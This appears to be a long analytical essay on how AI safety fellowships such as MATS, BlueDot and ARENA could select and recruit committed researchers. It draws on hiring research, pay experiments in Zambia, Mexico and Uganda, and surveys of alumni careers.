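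MATS calls this the easiest possible indicator to collect of whether a person is "in the field", and that phrase describes what it measures better than "motivation" does. To have a referee at a safety organisation, an applicant must usually have worked or studied with someone there, which takes skill, contacts and often being in the right city. Mentors could also read the references before ranking applicants, and may have trusted a colleague's judgment more than a stranger's or favoured applicants whose earlier work resembled their own. These factors would produce the same gap even if applicants with and without such referees cared equally about catastrophic risk.

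The ratings from the ninth cohort don't suggest that familiar referees identify much better fellows. The 32 fellows with a referee from a safety organisation averaged 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. The nine fellows with a referee from a science outside AI averaged higher still. Fellows with a referee from university AI research were more likely to be ranked in 2026 but had lower ratings in the earlier cohort. Because these groups are so small, the table is mainly a reason not to assume that the referees mentors know best are the most informative.

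Programmes would learn more about motivation from references if they asked about conduct. A referee asked whether an applicant is committed to AI safety may say yes out of politeness. It would be more useful to ask about a time when the applicant chose between an interesting task and an important one, or what the applicant did when a project stopped helping their career. Referees from outside AI safety can answer these questions just as well. MATS intends to keep showing reviewers which applicants have referees from safety organisations, while warning them not to give this too much weight. Reviewers may find the warning hard to follow if they see the referee's affiliation before they read the reference.

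### Interviews about past choices

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers mark the answers against a guide. The questions can ask about real events, such as "Tell me about a time when...". To learn about commitment, a programme could ask candidates about a time when they gave up something they wanted for a problem they thought mattered more, then ask how giving it up affected them and who else was involved. Vague answers would get low marks, specific answers higher marks, and answers confirmed by a referee the highest. Candidates can still exaggerate, but they have to keep the details consistent under questioning.

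Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, summarise their 2022 reanalysis of how well this method and many others predict job performance. The third column of the table gives the validity that about nine in ten settings would exceed. The last column gives the gain in performance, in standard deviations, if a programme filled 120 places from 600 finalists by one method alone instead of at random.

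| Method | Average validity | Low end of the usual range | Gain for 120 of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Biographical data, scored by what predicted success before | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Biographical data, scored by experts' judgment | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
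| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

A structured interview predicts performance more than twice as well as a casual conversation. Casual conversations also give insiders the greatest advantage, because the interviewer has no marking guide. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had heard the judgement "too rigid and rule-bound" from several people, in general conversations about moving into AI safety and about specific projects, but never about a particular job.

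Biographical data are answers to standard questions about a person's past, each given a fixed score. They work much better when employers base the scores on records of which answers correlated with success. AI safety programmes have no such records for commitment, so for now they could only use the weaker version, in which experts set the scores.

Integrity tests ask about honesty, rule-breaking and attitudes to misconduct. They are relevant to a programme that worries about people who misrepresent themselves, but their results vary widely between settings. The average of 0.31 also combines two analyses that disagree. *Systematic Overcorrection*, a draft of the 2022 reanalysis, gives an estimate of 0.44 from one of them, so the other must be well below 0.31. Most integrity tests are also questionnaires, which applicants can fake.

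These figures may overstate how well the methods work on newcomers. Sackett and colleagues note that about 80% of the studies in such reviews tested current employees, who weren't competing for the job. They also couldn't tell whether structured interviews work as well for people without experience, who have fewer relevant events to describe. Work samples don't suit jobs that people learn after they are hired, or bootcamps that promise to teach the skill being tested.

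### Predicting performance and predicting commitment

All the figures in the table concern how well people do a job. Some good predictors of performance do not predict whether people stay in it.

| Information about the applicant | Correlation with performance | Correlation with leaving or persisting |
|---|---|---|
| Experience before hiring | 0.06 | 0.00 (leaving) |
| Academic record | 0.21 | −0.02 (leaving) |
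| Biographical data on students | 0.39 (grades) | 0.25 (persisting) |

The first row comes from *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (2019), which combined 81 samples, and the second from *Making the Grade?*. The third comes from *Moving beyond the brag sheet*, which covered about 38,000 students. A programme that chose fellows by grades would probably get better researchers, but it would have no reason to expect them to stay in safety work longer than anyone else.

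The result for students is more encouraging, because it suggests that questions about someone's past can predict whether they will keep going. But persisting with a degree is mostly in the student's own interest. Leaving a job also doesn't always show a lack of commitment, since a committed researcher might leave a weak safety organisation for a better one. The closest estimate in the hiring research is still the one for a person's fit with an organisation, which had a validity of 0.24 for turnover. A similar figure would be an optimistic guess for a structured interview about past choices.

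### Trial work

Trial work lets a programme judge a candidate by a short piece of the real job. For his 2025 round, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 people then joined a paid five-week online phase, with three weeks of part-time preparation as they saw fit and two weeks of full-time research in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects went on to the main programme. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a similar two-phase arrangement for summer 2026.

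The method finds people whom a CV screen would miss. Five of Nanda's eight scholars in the eighth cohort had hardly any experience of interpretability. Two rounds later, 23 people from his training phase were also in MATS's central process, and 14 of them failed its second stage. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked eight of those 14 and five of the nine who had passed, almost the same proportion. Streams ranked none of the 892 other rejected applicants on the empirical track who had no special route forward. Nanda himself may have ranked some of the eight, in which case his trial influenced the result that appears to support it. MATS maintains that it scored them correctly by its own criteria, so Nanda seems to have been looking for something else.

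Shorter tests also measure research ability. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which 393 late-stage applicants evaluated an imaginary research direction. Scores on the exercise predicted the streams' choices about as well as the skills composite did (AUCs of 0.634 and 0.624). The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should help.

MATS also flagged 24 of these applicants for misusing AI tools. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of the best honest group. Cheating on a test is itself conduct, and it is better evidence about trustworthiness than a high score. Streams still ranked three of the 24.

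Trial work can give some evidence of motivation if mentors look for it. A candidate who drops an exciting result because a check contradicted it, or spends a free week on a tedious but necessary experiment, shows more than curiosity or ambition. Candidates can make such choices during Nanda's three unsupervised weeks, although they all know they are competing for a place.

Trials are demanding for candidates. Nanda acknowledges that the competition is very stressful for some, that people with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time, and that the sessions, held in the evening British time, are inconvenient for people in Asia. He pays a stipend during the five weeks, which helps those who can take leave. He also designed the phase to be worthwhile for people who don't advance, and the median participant rated it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

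MATS is testing fewer people for its newer Residency for researchers. It says it planned to invite only shortlisted applicants to an interview or a paid work test in the first week of December 2026.

### A second admission decision after months of observation

Staged admission extends a trial over months. A programme admits people to a first phase on fairly weak evidence and decides later who may continue. Pretending to care is much harder over four months of shared lunches and weekly meetings than in a 400-word application answer, and supervisors can see how fellows react when a project fails or a recruiter calls.

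MATS already makes a second decision, on who may extend their fellowship. In 2024, according to MATS, 50 fellows applied for a four-month extension and 72% got it. To get it, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, money from an independent funder, and a research plan that alumni and contractors judged to be good. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the extension as for fellows who show strong research potential. The second decision therefore repeats the first with better information about research ability, and makes little use of what MATS could have learnt about motivation.

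The decision is also lenient, since about 80% of applicants now get the extension. If mentors' judgment of motivation had a validity of 0.3, selecting the top 80% on that judgment would raise average motivation by 0.10 standard deviations. Nanda's cut from 32 people to eight would raise it by 0.38 if he selected for motivation. Mentors would also have to judge motivation separately, but their current ratings of mission alignment mostly follow their overall opinion of a fellow.

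Fellows may be franker when nothing depends on their answers. In a survey that 16 people answered at the end of the 2024 extension, some MATS fellows questioned their own motivation for technical work. If MATS used such answers to decide who stayed, fellows would soon stop giving them. Supervisors could record choices they saw fellows make, such as which project to work on, and leave out fellows' private doubts.

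Staged admission has a further drawback for a programme concerned about capabilities work, because it teaches people before the second decision. Someone rejected after three months leaves with most of the skills, so it makes most sense to put the cheapest and least technical teaching first. A reading course followed by a bootcamp and then a fellowship comes close to this, provided that each programme assesses what people did in the previous one and not just whether they completed it.

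When Yale's effective altruism group had too many good applicants, it guaranteed some of them a place in a later cohort if they applied again. Its organisers saw the need to reapply as another filter for commitment.

### How a newcomer would fare

Suppose a physics lecturer lives in a city with no AI safety group. She became worried about AI eight months ago and has read widely since. She has also written a careful 12-page criticism of a well-known safety proposal, but has shown it to nobody because she doesn't know anybody in the field. Three years ago she turned down a well-paid job in oil exploration to build a flood-warning system for her region. Her referees are her former doctoral supervisor and the engineer who ran the flood project.

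| Method | What the programme would see | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Count of activities | No courses, events or groups | Misses her |
| Referee from a safety organisation | None | Misses her |
| Question about what she has built or contributed | The flood system, and the criticism if she thinks to mention it | Finds her if work outside AI counts |
| Referees' accounts of her conduct | A costly choice that the engineer witnessed | Finds her |
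| Structured interview about past choices | The same choice, in detail | Finds her |
| Twelve-hour task | How quickly she learns | May find her, for her ability |
| Five-week trial | Her work in a pair, if she can take leave | May find her, or exclude her |
| Staged admission | Months of steady work, starting with an online course | Finds her slowly |

Most of the methods that would identify her are used late in selection. MATS contacts referees and interviews applicants only after it has narrowed the field, and in summer 2026 it lowered the research mark in its composite score for applicants whose experience was far from their chosen streams. An ambitious student with two courses, a conference and a referee at a safety organisation would look better than her on the first two rows of the table, whatever their reasons for applying.

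Newcomers can get in. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how an applicant with no machine learning or AI safety experience on their CV, and a poor score on a coding test, won a place in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team in 2026. The applicant believes that an essay proposing a detailed research project was the main reason they got an interview. But they had also written two mathematics papers, one with a well-known mathematician, and were interning at a large technology company. They spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, and eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them.

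*Does EA recruitment overly focus on skills* argues that effective altruism employers should filter for attitude in the first rounds, which would let in more newcomers who lack context. *Lateral workshop applications* describes a workshop that interviewed nearly everyone who could state the field's priorities clearly. That rule would help the lecturer, who has done the reading, but it would equally help anyone who had prepared the right answer.

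A programme could instead set aside some early interviews for applicants who have no contacts in the field and whose application forms describe one specific choice that required a sacrifice. Fifty half-hour interviews would take 25 hours. The engineer who ran the flood project could confirm the lecturer's story in a ten-minute call.

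## Influencing who applies through advertising, wording and pay

Whether the physics lecturer applies to a programme depends partly on where it advertises, how it describes itself and what it pays. Through these choices, a programme can influence self-selection, which is people's own decisions about whether to apply. This happens before any screening and doesn't rely on answers that applicants could fake. But an off-putting advert won't stop someone who badly wants the credential, so self-selection can change the mix of applicants but can't guarantee anyone's motives.

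### Advertising where committed people already are

ARENA's first selection criterion is how likely applicants are to pursue safety work. It says it advertises in "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours job board, established AI safety outlets and its own mailing list, to reach people who already know something about AI safety. Applications still rose by more than half between its seventh and eighth bootcamps. Of the 26 people who finished the eighth, 25 had a safety job, were seeking one or planned to seek one, and the other was heading for work that combines AI safety with biosecurity. ARENA had screened these people and taught them for weeks before asking about their plans, so the advertising explains only part of the result.

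BlueDot used a wider range of channels for its March 2024 course. Jones gives some figures for each.

| How applicants heard of the course | Accepted | Submitted a high-quality project | Dropped out | Missed at most one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% | – | – |
| Rational Animations, a YouTube channel | 15% | Some | 9% | 45% |
| Search engines | – | – | 7% | – |
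| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | None | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone | – | – | 17% | 30% |

For every 100 applications from LessWrong, BlueDot got about 19 high-quality projects, compared with about nine from 80,000 Hours and none from LinkedIn. But Jones warns that BlueDot accepted very few people from LinkedIn. If it accepted nine, and each had a 13% chance of producing a high-quality project, there would still be a 29% chance of getting none. The advertisements may also have been poor. Jones reports that in a preliminary analysis of the next round, results per dollar spent on LinkedIn were at least ten times better.

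Jones suspects that applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours had high acceptance rates partly because they shared BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety, although reviewers ignored where applicants came from unless the applicants mentioned it in their main answers. The project rates aren't fully independent of this either, because BlueDot judged projects on clear writing and direct relevance to AI safety, and many LessWrong users are used to writing up small pieces of research. A programme that advertised only in places like these would risk the conformity that Cremer described, even if its reviewers were fair.

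Rational Animations is the most encouraging example of advertising widely. BlueDot rejected 85% of the applicants who came through it, but those who got in attended more reliably than average and seldom dropped out. The main drawback was the time spent reading weak applications, and Jones was happy to keep receiving them once BlueDot had made its reviewing more efficient.

Relying on familiar channels also leaves people out. About 60% of the people BlueDot accepted had come on someone's recommendation, a third of them through the effective altruism community. MATS wanted postdocs to make up more than a tenth of its participants and was relying on the AI safety community to reach them, but it said in a comment on *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that the community didn't seem to be doing so. For its summer 2023 cohort, MATS advertised on Twitter and through the YouTube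 and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected this to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but had not yet seen a large influx.

### Stating the stakes bluntly

Lermen, who proposed the four test questions for MATS applicants, also wanted the programme to be more direct about its purpose. He suggested that its website might say that AI could kill literally everyone and invite people to do something about it. He compared vaguer wording to recruiting for the Apollo moon landings by expressing an interest in "aerospace challenges". The direct message might deter people who had heard that MATS looks good on an application for a PhD or a well-paid laboratory job. He accepted that it would put off others too, but thought it might be best for that to happen early.

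The benefit depends on who is deterred from applying. In the earlier example, 600 of 2,000 applicants sincerely want to reduce catastrophic risk. If a blunt advert deters a tenth of them and half of the other 1,400, the sincere share rises from 30% to 44% (540 of 1,240). The advert still helps if coaching lets 80% of the others pass a screening question that 90% of sincere applicants pass. A fellowship with 120 places would then get about 56 sincere fellows instead of 39. But if the advert deterred half of the sincere applicants and only 400 of the others, the sincere share of applicants would fall to 23%.

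One person who replied to Lermen gave reasons to expect the worse result. They argued that most of the public doesn't yet accept how severe the worst outcomes could be, so a speaker who is serious about the stakes will mostly get nervous laughter. They also thought that people who take extinction seriously, meet MATS's technical standard and aren't already committed to other projects must be exceedingly rare. On this view, a programme's purpose is to turn people into safety researchers, and a blunt advert would put off many potential recruits.

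The disagreement is partly about whether undecided people are worth recruiting, which Lermen doubts. An introductory course exists to present the arguments, so deterring undecided people would defeat its purpose. Losing some of them matters less for a fellowship with eighteen applicants for each place, but it would still lose some good newcomers, such as a statistician who finds talk of extinction embarrassing but would change her mind after a month of reading.

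Showing people the work is a gentler way to help them decide whether to apply. Several BlueDot participants told Jones that being able to read the whole curriculum online had influenced their decision. Another had read the curriculum and most of the website, then searched for other people's opinions of the course. Applicants who arrived through search engines had the lowest drop-out rate in the table, perhaps because more of them had looked into the course first.

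### Choosing an unprestigious name

AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme in which newcomers join research projects. One of its organisers likes the name because it isn't prestigious and "sounds kinda like a bootcamp", which keeps away people who want admiration or influence. The organiser acknowledged that prestige helps other programmes attract busy mentors and demanding funders. AI Safety Camp can manage without it because it looks for thoughtful project leaders who aren't yet well known.

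Critics argued that MATS had become more prestigious, so AI Safety Camp could not expect to attract the best people. Lucius Bushnaq, who has worked on interpretability at the safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that the two programmes have different aims and that MATS could not have replaced the spring 2022 camp for him. His case shows that a programme without prestige can attract someone who goes on to do safety research, but not whether the camp's name kept status-seekers away, and the organiser gave no figures on that.

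A plain name also has less effect once a programme is known to lead to good jobs. MATS has a plain name too, but its alumni's careers have made it prestigious.

### Pay, career prospects and public spirit

Like prestige, good pay and career prospects may attract talented people to a fellowship who care less about its mission. Economists have tested this with public service jobs in poor regions, where governments and charities want workers who are both able and public-spirited.

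In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues studied a government drive in Zambia to recruit two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. They randomly assigned each of 48 districts one of two recruitment posters. One read "Want to serve your community?" and promised skills for helping family and neighbours. The other advertised the chance to "boost your career" and listed better-paid posts, such as nurse, that recruits might reach later. Neither poster stated a salary.

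The researchers scored public spirit by asking applicants whether they expected to stay in the community and how far they saw its interests as their own. Local panels then chose two people for each community from about seven applicants per post.

| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' school exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Applicants' public spirit | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Exam score of those the panels chose | 27.2 | 25.6 |
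| Public spirit of those the panels chose | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted applicants who were more able but seemed slightly less public-spirited. The difference in public spirit could be chance, and it disappeared among the people the panels chose. All recruits then trained together for a year and learnt about the same career opportunities, so any later difference in their work should come mainly from who had applied.

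Over 18 months, the workers who answered the career poster made 29% more household visits. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by a quarter. About 18% of workers in each group had stopped reporting visits once their compulsory first year was over, so the ambitious recruits didn't leave sooner.

Ashraf and colleagues explain the result with a model of who applies. A person applies if

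chance of selection × value of the job − cost of applying > value of the best alternative

The job's value to an applicant includes pay, prospects and the satisfaction of helping, which is greater for public-spirited people. Able people have better alternatives, so they apply only if they care a lot about helping. Better prospects attract some people who care less, but the most able new applicants still have to be very public-spirited to prefer the job to their alternatives. A panel that picks the most able applicants will therefore also get public-spirited ones.

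In Mexico, the government varied the salary itself when it was hiring 350 development agents for poor and often violent areas, and 2,254 people applied. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports that 106 recruitment sites were randomly assigned to advertise either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. According to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, applicants at the higher wage scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and 0.09 higher on an index of motivation for public service. They had also earned 22% more in their previous jobs. The higher wage raised the share of people who accepted a job offer from 43% to 58%.

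The study didn't follow the agents into their jobs, so it can't show whether the better-paid ones worked harder or stayed longer. The motivation scores came from the job's entrance exam. A higher salary gives applicants more reason to exaggerate their public spirit, and the difference of 0.09 is small compared with the gap Birkeland and colleagues found between applicants and other people.

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found the opposite in Uganda, where BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting part-time health promoters. Promoters visited households to give health advice and sold products such as soap and pain relievers for a small profit. Their earnings varied widely, so leaflets could truthfully emphasise different figures. Randomly chosen groups of women read that promoters earned up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), up to 30,000 ($9), or at least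 7,000 ($2).

According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, advertising the highest earnings figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But it made women who had already volunteered in health less likely to apply. In a separate group that only read the leaflet and answered questions, about 47% of women who saw the highest figure thought the job put earning money above improving health, compared with 40% of those who saw the lowest.

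The promoters who had seen the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Those who had seen the lowest figure also did more of the checks on pregnant women and new mothers that were central to the job. The Ugandan evidence on motivation is harder to dismiss as faking than scores on a motivation test, because past volunteering and quitting are things people did.

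### Why the experiments disagree

What applicants already knew about the job probably explains part of the difference. Deserranno argues that the Ugandan women knew little about the job and treated the pay as a clue to its purpose. The clue was strong because one figure was 29 times higher than another. In Mexico the two salaries differed by only a third, and in Zambia both posters described the same year of training in community health.

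The selectors also differed in how much choice they had. In Zambia the panels could choose from several applicants, and gave most weight to exam scores. An applicant without high scores, high public spirit or career ambitions had about a 9% chance of selection. Being in the top three on exam scores added 15 to 19 percentage points, and being in the top three for public spirit added 3 to 7. A BRAC officer had only two or three women to choose from, so less committed applicants were more likely to get the job.

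Dal Bó and colleagues show that the result also depends on whether able people tend to be public-spirited. In their model, people apply if the salary plus the value they place on public service is at least what they could earn elsewhere. If ability and public spirit are unrelated, raising the salary attracts people who care less, and average motivation falls. But if each extra 1,000 pesos of value placed on public service goes with 2,000 pesos more in outside earnings, low pay deters the most motivated people, because they have the best alternatives. Someone who values public service at 4,000 pesos could then earn 8,000 elsewhere, so they would turn down a salary of 3,750 pesos, worth 7,750 to them in total, but accept 5,000.

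Nobody knows how ability and concern about catastrophic risk are related among potential AI safety researchers. If Kidd is right that alarmed people are reluctant to become founders, the relationship may be negative for at least one kind of talent. Among technical researchers it could be positive, since people who follow AI closely have both more skill and more reason to worry.

*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of slides on a later study, reports that community monitoring and financial incentives mattered for public services but that recruitment produced "little movement". Changing an advert may therefore have less effect elsewhere than it did in Zambia or Uganda.

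### What this means for stipends and prestige

Ashraf and colleagues set out three conditions for expecting a result like Zambia's in other settings. People must know that the job has social value, selectors must be able to identify the most capable applicants, and capable people must have more to gain elsewhere than in the job.

AI safety fellowships meet the first condition if they state their purpose clearly. This is a better reason for blunt wording than the hope of deterring careerists. They meet the second condition only partly. MATS has plenty of applicants to choose from, but its coding test scores have almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings.

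The third condition is the most doubtful. MATS's stipend works out to about $83,000 a year, far less than a strong engineer can earn at an AI company. But the engineer may expect the fellowship to lead to a better job, and that expectation works like extra pay. The table shows how much people with different alternatives would have to value the work itself, in dollars, for the fellowship to be worthwhile. It leaves out the time and effort of applying and the risk of rejection.

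| Earnings elsewhere over twelve weeks | Stipend of $19,200 | Stipend doubled | Stipend of $19,200 and a credential worth $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $30,000 | $10,800 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $60,000 | $40,800 | $21,600 | $25,800 |

Someone who gives up $30,000 in earnings to take a place at the current stipend must care about the work, or at least enjoy it. They needn't care at all if the credential is worth $15,000 to them, or if MATS doubles the stipend. In all three cases, taking a place shows nothing about the motivation of someone who would otherwise earn $15,000, as many students would.

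Cutting the stipend would make acceptance a stronger sign of motivation, but it would also exclude committed people with families or debts. The Mexican results are a reason to pay adequately, regardless of how pay affects motivation. Each additional ten kilometres between home and work reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower wage but hardly at all at the higher one. Fellows often have to move to Berkeley or London for a few months, which is a much bigger obstacle than a longer commute.

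A programme can pay well without making pay the main attraction. After the Ugandan study, BRAC began to emphasise that health promoters were volunteers and to play down the earnings. A fellowship could open its adverts with the problem it works on and put the stipend further down, where applicants who need the money will still find it.

Ambition is a bigger problem for AI safety than it was in Zambia, because an ambitious AI safety fellow may advance by joining a capabilities team. The Zambian poster advertised a career in the public health service, so a recruit who won promotion would still be treating patients. By 2019 only five of the 307 health workers had applied for the training that leads to higher posts. Ashraf and colleagues warn that attracting people who expect to move on is a greater drawback where keeping them in the original post matters.

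Their experiment also supports improving the applicant pool as well as screening. The measured traits accounted for only 44% of the difference in household visits between the two groups of workers, so the career poster had apparently attracted people with useful qualities that the scores did not measure. A programme that only raised its required scores, without changing the pool, would have missed those qualities.

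AI safety programmes could run a similar test. MATS's website has invited people to "launch your career in AI alignment & security", which is close to the Zambian career poster, and Lermen's wording could be the alternative. MATS could send one version to half of the universities on its list and the other to the rest. Some students would see both versions, because students at different universities share online groups. In Zambia, the distance between rural districts largely prevented this.

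Comparing only the fellows would show little, because if about 2% go into capabilities work at frontier companies, 60 fellows from each advert would include only one or two such people. MATS would learn more by checking what all the applicants, including those it rejected, were doing two years later.

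## Whether motivation lasts and can be taught after admission

A programme that checked on its applicants two years later would learn where they had gone, but not why. Someone may be doing safety work because they were already heading there when the programme admitted them (a selection effect), or because the programme changed what they wanted or were able to do (a treatment effect). If training has little effect on what people want, a programme has to find motivated people at the start. If training often makes people care more, a strict motivation screen turns away some people the programme could have motivated.

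### Telling selection from training

The near-miss comparison that Thomas-Walters proposed can separate the effect of selection from the effect of training. Suppose that two years after a selection round, 80% of the fellows work on AI safety, along with 65% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place and 30% of all applicants. The near misses looked almost as good as the weakest fellows and got no training, so of the 50-percentage-point gap between fellows and all applicants, about 35 points probably come from selection and only 15 from the programme. Of 120 fellows, 96 would be doing safety work, and about 78 of them would have done it anyway.

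Thomas-Walters suggested counting who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Researchers could look up most of this on public career pages, so the result wouldn't depend on who answers a survey. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and those who never got a place would be a natural comparison group.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 65%, a study needs about 135 people on each side of the cut-off, so it would have to combine several rounds or programmes. Capabilities work is much harder to study because it is rare. Detecting a difference between 2% and 4% takes about 1,100 people on each side, and MATS had trained only 446 fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 round. Studying near misses could therefore show within a few years whether training moves people into safety work, but not whether it keeps them out of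 capabilities work.

Rejection may also discourage people from working on AI safety. Kidd has written that it would be "deeply unfortunate" if many people were giving up on AI safety because they couldn't break into the field. If rejection does discourage near misses, their 65% is lower than it would have been without the programme, and part of the 15-point gap is harm to them rather than benefit to the fellows. Near misses who get into another fellowship can have the opposite effect, making the programme's benefit look smaller than it is. Kidd also says that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers. They may reach safety jobs eventually, so a study should record both whether and how quickly each person did.

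Some commenters on Thomas-Walters's audit wanted a lottery among the strongest applicants, which would remove most of these problems. Kidd objected that advanced AI may be only a few years away, that a weaker cohort would waste the best mentors' time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that Kidd's urgency was a reason to study past rounds, since doing so would not change anyone's admission.

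BlueDot has tried to separate the two effects by using people's applications. It traced the 342 people who took its 2022 alignment course. About 18 were working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them, and 123 were doing so roughly full time by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them wouldn't be in AI safety without the course.

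That judgment has no comparison group, and AI became far more prominent in those two years, which may have changed some minds without BlueDot. Still, those 20 people are the ones BlueDot is most likely to have influenced, and a screening question about career plans would probably have counted against them.

AI Safety Camp commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its impact. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin followed 101 participants from three camps, identified those who did more safety research afterwards, and judged whether each would have done so without the camp. They acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so participants who seemed to progress sharply may not have needed it. Two of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

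### What MATS alumni do

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

The 72 people who replied were 46% of alumni, so about 85 of roughly 157 didn't reply. The share of all alumni who did alignment work would be 36% if none of those 85 did and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a form about it. If a tenth of those who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the share for all alumni would be about 6%, not the 1.4% found among those who replied.

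A few people can also change the capabilities figure a lot. MATS first published it as 7%, then corrected it because two of the five people counted hadn't completed one of these programmes and two others had answered too late. Including the two late answers would give three of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because other alumni who answered late were left out.

In a LessWrong thread about the survey, someone writing on behalf of MATS said that its long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If about 80% of alumni work in safety, then about 10% work in capabilities, five times Kidd's estimate. Both figures could be right if Kidd's 2% covers only frontier companies and most of the alumni in capabilities work elsewhere. On the earlier break-even calculation, the benefit would then be cancelled if a capabilities researcher did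 eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, instead of 49 times. The same writer thought the programme was nowhere near that point, and guessed that one additional safety researcher offsets closer to 100 capabilities researchers.

A survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, and MATS could match 106 of them to cohorts from the fourth onwards. The survey found high rates of work at AI safety organisations and at frontier laboratories, but the two categories overlap, so these rates are not shares of employment. In the second part of the eighth cohort, 94% of respondents come under safety organisations and 100% under frontier laboratories. Across all 106 people, the rates imply about 101 at safety organisations and 86 at frontier laboratories, so at least 81 come under both. Perhaps the survey counted a company like Anthropic under both headings, or counted past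 jobs as well as present ones. MATS also warns that respondents chose to take part and were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

When the same survey asked how MATS had helped, respondents most often named research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Caring more about AI risk is not among the listed answers. Its absence may only reflect the options on the form, but it fits Kidd's description of MATS as a way to speed people up.

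MATS's advertisement for its summer 2026 round says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but its announcement on an academic mailing list limits that figure to people who graduated before 2025. MATS later gave a figure of 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The drop needn't mean that recent fellows care less, because some may still be studying or looking for work.

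### Why an employer's name settles little

Frontier companies employ people to make models safer and people to make them more powerful, often under the same job title. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" to build models with deliberate flaws, so that safety researchers could study them. Someone training the next Claude model could have the same title. MATS says that alumni on safety teams at these companies generally ticked "alignment/control" in the survey, but some also ticked "capabilities".

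A follow-up study would have to look at the team, the project and who uses the result. Even then, researchers would disagree about some cases. A participant in the LessWrong thread argued that methods for making today's models behave well may help people build stronger models sooner without helping to control them. By that standard, a good part of the 78% would be counted in the opposite category.

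People at organisations with no product to sell can also leave for capabilities work. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. In April 2025 he left to lead Mechanize, whose stated goal was the "full automation of all work" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). His Mechanize co-founders, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, also came from Epoch. At the time, one person on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that Mechanize would be another Anthropic, a company whose founders had ties to effective altruism and which ended up advancing AI capabilities.

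Mechanize now trains AI agents to write software. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google was in talks in August 2026 to hire Mechanize's staff and license its technology in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. A count of former Epoch staff would show three people leaving for capabilities work, but it would be a poor measure of the size of the effect.

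Money may have played a part, but the founders also reject the case for catastrophe, so they may never have had the commitment that critics expected of them, rather than lost it. Testing whether they would resist a high salary would have missed this. Asking them directly what they believed might have revealed it, if they had no reason to hide it.

### How commitment changes over the years

Nobody has published a long-term study of commitment among people trained in AI safety. The nearest evidence concerns effective altruists, who use the term "value drift" for a gradual loss of altruistic commitment. Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* describes 38 people he knew who had been giving about half or about a tenth of their income, or doing something equivalent. Roughly half had drifted within five years. Most had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Savoie found no single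 cause, but many of those who drifted had started work, moved city, married or had children.

*More empirical data on value drift* (Todd, 2020) collects this and several other estimates. Benjamin Todd, who worked at 80,000 Hours, counted people as having dropped out if they had stopped both engaging with the movement and working on the paths it considers valuable. The table gives his main figures, though those for Savoie's acquaintances use a looser test, counting people who gave less than before.

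| Group | People | Years | Dropped out or drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's acquaintances giving about half their income | 16 | 5 | 44% |
| Savoie's acquaintances giving about a tenth | 22 | 5 | 64% |
| Early staff and volunteers at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 | 18% |
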